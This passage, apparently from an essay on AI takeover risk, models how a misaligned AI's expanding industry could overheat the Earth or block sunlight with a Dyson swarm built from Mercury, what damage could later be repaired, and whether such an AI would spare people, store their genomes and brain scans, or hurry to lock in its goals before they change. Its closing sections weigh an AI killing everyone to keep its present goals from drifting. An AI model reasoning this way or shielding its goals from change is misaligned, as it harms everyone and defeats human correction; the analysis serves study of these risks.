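At 120,000 TW, this would take about 140 years. Evaporating the water would take nearly six times as much energy and another 830 years, for a total of about 970 years. These figures assume that the Earth continues to radiate only as much heat as it receives from the Sun. If it radiated 282 watts per square metre, the limit for saturated air, the total would rise to nearly 1,200 years.

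If industry instead kept doubling every 1.44 years, within about 31 years it would have released enough heat to boil away the oceans. By then it would be using nearly three million times as much power as humanity does today, and many of its machines would have to work surrounded by steam. Hotter surroundings also make power plants less efficient. The theoretical maximum efficiency of a plant that runs on steam at 600 kelvins (327 °C) falls from 52% to 38% as its surroundings warm from 15 °C to 100 °C. Even an AI with no concern for people would therefore have reasons to limit the heat on Earth and expand in space.

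In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how long waste heat would take to bring the Earth's surface, rather than the whole ocean, to 100 °C. If energy use grew by 15% a year, as AI's electricity use has over the last five years, it would take 67 years, or about 14 doublings. If energy use doubled every 1.44 years, it would take 21 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, notes that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then.

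### Dismantling Mercury to collect sunlight

An AI that moved its industry into space could still harm people on Earth by blocking the Sun. The usual proposal for collecting most of a star's energy is a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the star. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how long it would take to build one from the planet Mercury.

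Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it becomes more collectors, which beam their power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as usable power,
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material,
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and
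- it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit.

Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its material would leave in the last four years. The usable half, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would amount to about 4 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

The last collectors would reach their orbits about five years after the planet was gone, so the swarm would be complete around year 36. People on Earth would notice little for about three decades and then lose most of their sunlight within a few years. In a simplified version of the calculation, the collecting area doubles about every eight months, so half the light would disappear in the last eight months.

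The five-year delay largely sets this pace. Under the other assumptions, each square metre of collectors supplies enough power to launch material for about 135 more each year. With a half-year delay, the formula for growth with construction delays gives a complete swarm after about six years. Thinner collectors would shorten this further, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the reflecting film itself to be only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. These estimates don't include the time an AI would need to get the first machines to Mercury.

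The Earth would not necessarily freeze, although Soares expected it to. The collectors would have to give off the heat they absorbed, which they would do as infrared radiation. If they radiated it equally in all directions and the Earth absorbed its share, a simple calculation puts the Earth's temperature at about 5 °C. But plants cannot grow on this infrared radiation, so harvests would fail in the dark.

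Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that only a swarm outside the Earth's orbit could both keep its solar cells cool enough to work well and let life on Earth continue. But a complete swarm there would trap enough heat to warm the Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A partial swarm at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun could collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

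An AI could also leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that the Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, but argues that an AI with no wish to help people would not give up even that. People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, a weaker producer can still gain from trade, but this doesn't guarantee that people could make anything worth more to the AI than the light they use.

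The gap might also deprive the AI of more than the half-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. For the whole Sun to be visible from the Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 850,000 kilometres wide. About 14 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through it, 30,000 times as much as reaches the Earth. The AI could catch the light that misses the Earth with collectors farther out, or close the gap and light the Earth with lamps. If it did neither, a willingness to give up a billionth of its resources would not be enough.

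### Doublings and dates

The dates in the table count from the end of the slow early phase of growth. The column for 16-day doublings assumes that fusion or power from space could grow as fast as Binder's panels, which is doubtful. For the Mercury swarm, that column shows the version with a half-year delay. The last column uses a doubling time of 1.44 years or, for the swarm, Armstrong and Sandberg's own timetable. It adds four years for the slow start and assumes one helpful change in the AI's goals per century on average.

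| Event | Doublings of power use | Time at 1.44 years per doubling | Time at 16 days per doubling | Chance of a helpful change by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger begins, if panels take cropland first | 4.5 | 6.5 years | 2.4 months | 10% |
| Panels cover all land | 8.4 | 12 years | 4.4 months | 15% |
| Industrial heat sufficient for 12 °C of warming | 8–10 | 11–15 years | 4–5 months | 14–17% |
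| Runaway greenhouse threshold | 9.2 to at least 10.3 | 13 to at least 15 years | about 5 months | 16–17% |
| Industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight | 12.6 | 18 years | 6.6 months | 20% |
| Mercury swarm blocks most sunlight | separate timetable | 36 years | 6 years | 33% |
| Whole ocean reaches 100 °C, if growth stops at 12.6 doublings | 12.6 | 160 years | 140 years | 80% |
| Ocean has evaporated, if growth stops at 12.6 doublings | 12.6 | 990 years | 970 years | over 99% |

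## What could be restored afterwards

An AI that came to care about people and nature only after destroying much of both could still use its industry to repair some of the damage. If it had covered a meadow with solar panels, it could remove them and let the plants slowly return. But if the meadow had been the only home of a beetle species that nobody ever collected, no amount of time or energy would bring the beetle back, because there would be no record of how to build one.

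### Soil, forests and climate

Tropical forests can recover surprisingly fast. In *Multidimensional tropical forest recovery*, Poorter, Craven and colleagues (2021) studied abandoned fields and pastures at 77 sites in Latin America and West Africa. They compared plots abandoned at different times, rather than following one forest for a century, and measured how close each had come to old forest in 12 respects. After 20 years, plots had reached an average of 78% of old-forest values. Topsoil nearly recovered within ten years, and the number of tree species within 25 to 60. The total mass of the trees and the mix of species took more than 120 years.

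But people had used most of this land fairly lightly, so it still had its soil, buried seeds, living stumps and some old trees. An AI that built on the land might scrape it down to bare rock. Measured rates of soil formation at two British sites were between 0.026 and 0.096 millimetres a year. At those rates, ten centimetres of new soil would take roughly 1,000 to 4,000 years to form.

Carbon dioxide takes longer still. The ocean absorbs most of it within a few centuries, but a sizeable share stays in the air. According to *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009), reactions with carbonate minerals remove some of that share over several thousand years, and the weathering of other rocks removes the rest over hundreds of thousands. After a large natural release 55 million years ago, recovery took perhaps 150,000 years. An AI that burned most of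 the world's coal would leave a larger share of its emissions in the air than people have so far, because seawater that has already absorbed a lot of carbon dioxide takes up a smaller share of any more that is added.

Heat also leaves the deep ocean slowly. The IPCC (2021) calls deep-ocean warming irreversible over centuries to millennia. Seawater expands as it warms, and the resulting rise in sea level takes over a thousand years to reverse even if carbon dioxide returns to its old level.

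### New species

The slowest natural process is the evolution of new species. *Delayed biological recovery from extinctions throughout the fossil record* (Kirchner and Weil, 2000) found that new kinds of sea animals appeared fastest about ten million years after extinctions had peaked. In a comment on the profile page *About Christopher Michael Lowery*, Anne Weil explains that the database did not account for how few rocks survive from some periods. When other researchers corrected for this, the general delay disappeared, but long recoveries remained after mass extinctions, which is what an AI that cleared the planet would cause.

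One explanation for slow recovery is that an extinction removes ways of living as well as species. A tree feeds insects, the insects feed birds, and the birds carry seeds. With the tree gone, there is less for a new species to live on. Christopher Lowery describes a test of this idea in *Explanation for Delayed Recovery after Mass Extinction Events*. He and Andy Fraass studied how foraminifera, single-celled plankton that leave detailed fossils, recovered from the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The complexity of their bodies recovered before the number of species did, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Evolution imposes speed limit on recovery after mass extinctions* (2019). The plankton seem to have had to evolve new ways of living before they could split into many species again. But this is one group of organisms, and Lowery allows that climate and chance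 may also have played some part.

According to Aarhus University's *Mammals cannot evolve fast enough to escape current extinction crisis*, mammals would need three to five million years to make up for the losses expected over the next 50 years, even if extinctions then fell to their natural rate. The estimate measures lost evolutionary history, not just the number of species, so losing one of the hundreds of kinds of shrew counts for less than losing the last sabre-toothed cat. Discover's *Mammals Are Going Extinct so Fast That Biodiversity Will Need Millions of Years to Recover* adds that diversity could recover within 500,000 years if extinctions stopped at once. Fifty years of delay would therefore add millions of years to the recovery even at the human pace of extinction, and a ruling AI could cause far more losses in less time.

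Recovery also depends on what survives elsewhere. In *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* (2023), Michielsen, Goodman and colleagues used family trees of the island's mammals to estimate how often species arrive, split into new ones and die out naturally. Madagascar has lost at least 30 of its roughly 250 mammal species since people settled there.

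| Madagascar's mammals | Time to regain the diversity of pre-human times | Time to regain today's diversity if all threatened species die out |
|---|---|---|
| Bats | 1.6 million years | 2.9 million years |
| All others | 2.9 million years | 23 million years |

Bats recover sooner because they can fly in from the mainland. Of the 33 arrivals that gave rise to the island's mammals, 28 were by bats. If an AI had wiped out Africa's bats too, none could fly in. Even after 23 million years, only the number of species would have recovered, and the lemurs would still be extinct.

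### What technology could speed up

An AI's industry could shorten some of these times enormously. Suppose it had put half of the carbon in the world's fossil fuels into the air, about 14 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If removing a tonne takes 10 gigajoules, roughly what present machines need, the whole job takes:

1.4 × 10¹³ tonnes × 10¹⁰ J = 1.4 × 10²³ joules

That is more than 200 years of humanity's present energy use, or about nine months of output from an industry that had covered all land with solar panels. The AI would also have to build the machines and find somewhere to put the carbon.

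An ocean heated to 100 °C would take at least 800 years to cool under ordinary sunlight, because the damp air above it would let only slightly more heat escape than the Sun supplied. An AI with enough collectors in space could shade the Earth completely and cut this to about 130 years.

Forests are harder to restore quickly because trees take time to grow. An AI could still save decades by making soil from crushed rock and compost and planting the right mix of seedlings instead of waiting for seeds to arrive by chance.

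| Damage | Natural recovery | Rough guess for an AI with a large industry |
|---|---|---|
| Ten centimetres of lost soil | 1,000–4,000 years | Years, if soil organisms survive somewhere |
| Cleared tropical forest | Over 120 years | Decades, if its seeds survive |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | Hundreds of thousands of years | Years |
| Ocean at 100 °C | At least 800 years | About 130 years |
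| Mammal diversity after 50 more years of losses | 3–5 million years | Decades or centuries, for species with usable records |

Energy and machines could therefore solve most of the physical problems. The living part of each repair needs something to copy.

### Records of species

The best record of a species is a frozen living cell. In 2020, American scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, and a later clone from the same cells has had young. Cloning also briefly reversed the extinction of the bucardo, a Spanish wild goat. The last bucardo died in 2000, and in 2003 researchers produced a clone from its frozen skin, but the kid died of a lung defect within minutes.

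Restoring a species from only its DNA sequence is much harder. In April 2025, the company Colossal Biosciences presented three pups as dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolves. The company says the two species share 99.5% of their DNA, which leaves about 12 million differences, so the pups are grey wolves with a few dire wolf traits. An advanced AI might write the whole genome from scratch, but it would still need an egg and a womb, or substitutes for them.

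Few species have records this good. The Earth BioGenome Project aims to sequence every named species of animal, plant, fungus and other complex organism. By the end of 2024, it had about 3,500 genomes that met its quality standard, equal to 0.2% of the roughly 1.7 million named species, and most species probably have no name yet. The Frozen Zoo in San Diego keeps living cells from about 1,300 kinds of animals, equal to less than 2% of all vertebrate species.

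Plants would be easier to restore. The Millennium Seed Bank in England holds seeds from about 40,000 species, around a tenth of all plant species. Seeds can last a long time, and Israeli researchers have grown date palms from seeds about 2,000 years old.

Museums could add many more species, since they hold roughly a billion specimens and DNA often survives in dried skins and bones. DNA breaks down faster in heat, so an AI that warmed the planet would also be destroying these records. Frozen cells are even more fragile because their tanks need regular refills of liquid nitrogen. A takeover that stopped deliveries could ruin the cells within months, before any factory was built nearby.

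An AI could prevent most of this loss by taking samples before it started building. The genomes would be easy to store. At a billion letters per genome and two bits per letter, those of all named species would fit into less than half a petabyte, and a few error-corrected copies could preserve them almost indefinitely. Finding every species would be the hard part. A genome also doesn't record what animals learn from each other, such as migration routes, and one individual's DNA doesn't contain the genetic variety of a population.

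### New people and revived people

Humans are among the best-recorded species. Databases hold the genomes of more than a million people, and clinics store large numbers of frozen embryos. If these survived, an AI with artificial wombs could create a new human population after the last person had died. It would have to raise the first generation itself and teach the children languages and history from recordings. By the definition of irreversible change used here, the loss of the human species could then be reversible, but the deaths would not be, because the new people would be different people.

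Bringing back the dead would require a record of each person's brain. In *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay addressed to AI systems, Turchin (2021) recommends that an AI that has to kill people should freeze their brains, or at least scan them, so that it can reconstruct the people later. The AI in the *AI 2027* scenario makes such scans.

Whether this could work depends first on how well the brain is preserved. Many neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between nerve cells and their strength. Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of death, so someone killed and left in a street for a few days would probably be beyond recovery. But a carefully preserved brain can keep much more of its structure. In 2018, a team won a prize for fixing a pig's brain with chemicals and then cooling it, because electron microscope images showed its connections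 intact. The chemicals kill the cells, so such a brain could never wake up, but a machine might be able to read its structure.

Reading a human brain would be a huge task. In 2024, researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells. A human brain has 86 billion, around 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram might also leave out chemical details that matter to memory or character.

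An AI might keep records of species but not of people because recording people would take far more data. If a person's brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes ten bytes to describe, one person needs a petabyte, more than the genomes of all named species together. Eight billion people would need 8 × 10²⁴ bytes, or about 270 billion of today's larger hard drives. Turchin expects advanced storage to hold vastly more than this in a few milligrams of matter, so the storage would matter little to a mature AI, though it could take up a serious share of a young AI's resources. A young AI could use fewer resources at first by preserving brains chemically and scanning them later.

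Suppose that the record were perfect. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the revived person was the one who died.

On one view, a person is a pattern of memories, habits and character. Someone whose pattern starts running again after 500 years has survived, much as a patient survives an operation during which all brain activity stops. On another view, a person is a particular living body or brain, and what wakes up is a new person with a dead person's memories. Defenders of this view point out that an AI could make two copies from one scan. The copies would be two people, so they could not both be the original, and neither would have a better claim than the other. One reply, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that strict identity is not what matters. If both copies carry on someone's memories and plans, that person has most of what they would want from survival.

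Neither argument is generally accepted, and the dispute itself could be dangerous. Turchin worries that an AI might read that personal identity is an illusion and conclude that it is acceptable to kill people and replace them.

If revival counts as survival, the deadline for help moves from a person's death to the loss of the record. Suppose there is an even chance of each of three things: that the AI makes usable records of the people it kills, that revival from them is possible, and that the revived person is the same person. Suppose also that the records last 1,000 years, that helpful changes come once a century on average, and that any such change leads to revival. Then about 12% of the dead would come back in expectation, compared with a 2.5% chance of a helpful change before the killing in *AI 2027*. But if the rate at which the AI's goals change halved every ten years, the 12% would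 fall to under 2%.

### Would an AI keep its options open?

An AI would decide whether to spare people, or to make records, before any change in its goals. To do either, it would need a reason that made sense to it then.

Turchin advises an AI to put off all irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself or has completely explored the universe, whichever comes first. An AI that spares people can still kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. As it learns more about the universe, it may find an unforeseen use for people. They might help it predict what other civilisations are like, for example, or be worth something in a trade with one. The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation designed to test how it treats weaker beings.

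Taken literally, this advice is far too strict, since it would also stop the AI from mining Mercury, which it could never put back exactly as it was. A more reasonable rule is to keep an option whenever its expected value is greater than what the AI gives up to keep it. Suppose sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and people would add 1% to what it achieves if they turned out to be useful. Under this rule, the AI would spare them if the chance of their being useful were more than one in ten million.

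But the same reasoning may only justify keeping records of humans. An AI that thinks it might need humans one day could store their genomes and brain scans, kill everyone, and recreate them later. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AIs, replies that destroying the biosphere and then resurrecting it could take more resources than leaving it alone, and that resurrected people would be much less inclined to trust the AI. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because the AI would spend resources on resurrection only if it needed people again. If it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, sparing people would be the better plan only if resurrection took more than 1,000 times as many resources as sparing them, ignoring the few resources needed for the records. The point about trust is stronger, but only if the AI wants something from people that it can't simply take.

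These arguments were also written to persuade an AI, which left little reason to look for equally good arguments on the other side. Turchin estimates that such a message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

### Would an AI hurry instead?

An AI that is unsure whether people will be useful has a reason to keep them, but one that expects its goals to change may have a reason to get rid of them. Suppose an AI wants as much industry as possible and knows that people won't help with it, but suspects that in twenty years it will love them. By its present standards, that change would be a disaster, so it has a reason to prevent it. A government that expects to lose the next election has a similar reason to sign contracts that its successor can't cancel.

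| What the AI is unsure about | How it judges the future | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people will be useful | By its present goals | Keep people or records of them |
| What its present goals really require | By its present goals, once it has worked them out | Wait, and keep people or records until then |
| Whether it will have different goals later | By its present goals | Secure its goals, or act before they change |
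| Whether it will have different goals later | By whatever goals it has at the time | Keep as many options as possible |

The AI in the last row resembles the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. It would be the most likely to keep people alive for the sake of goals it does not yet have.

The motive to hurry could easily be stronger than a faint wish to spare people. Suppose an AI sees a 10% chance that its goals will come to favour humans, and expects that it would then spend 1% of its resources on them. By its present goals, the expected loss is a thousandth of its resources, which is a million times the billionth that sparing people might take. If killing everyone would prevent that loss, an AI with only a faint motive to spare them would do it.

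But killing humans might not prevent the loss of resources. An AI that had come to care about humans could recreate them from stored DNA, and if Chakrabarti is right about resurrection, this might use more resources than sparing them would have. To prevent it, the earlier AI would also have to destroy every genome, embryo and brain scan. Even then, the changed AI might spend the same resources on some other kind of creature. Killing people does nothing to keep the old goals in place, so an AI worried about drift would usually do better to store its goals securely and check its copies against them.

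A hurried AI is therefore more likely to build fast than to make a special effort to kill people. People would then die because the AI cleared their land sooner. Whatever it had turned into factories before its goals changed would stay that way for some time, and probes already sent to other stars would be hard to recall.

An AI that expects its goals to change and has no reliable way to stop it has the most reason to hurry. Its goals are also the most likely to change in people's favour. In the timing formula, a high rate of change, r, might then come with a short deadline, T. Suppose that an AI's goals change every ten years on average, that a tenth of the changes help people, and that the AI takes 12 years to cover all land. The chance of a helpful change by then is 11%. If its goals changed every five years and it rushed to finish in three, the chance would be only 6%.
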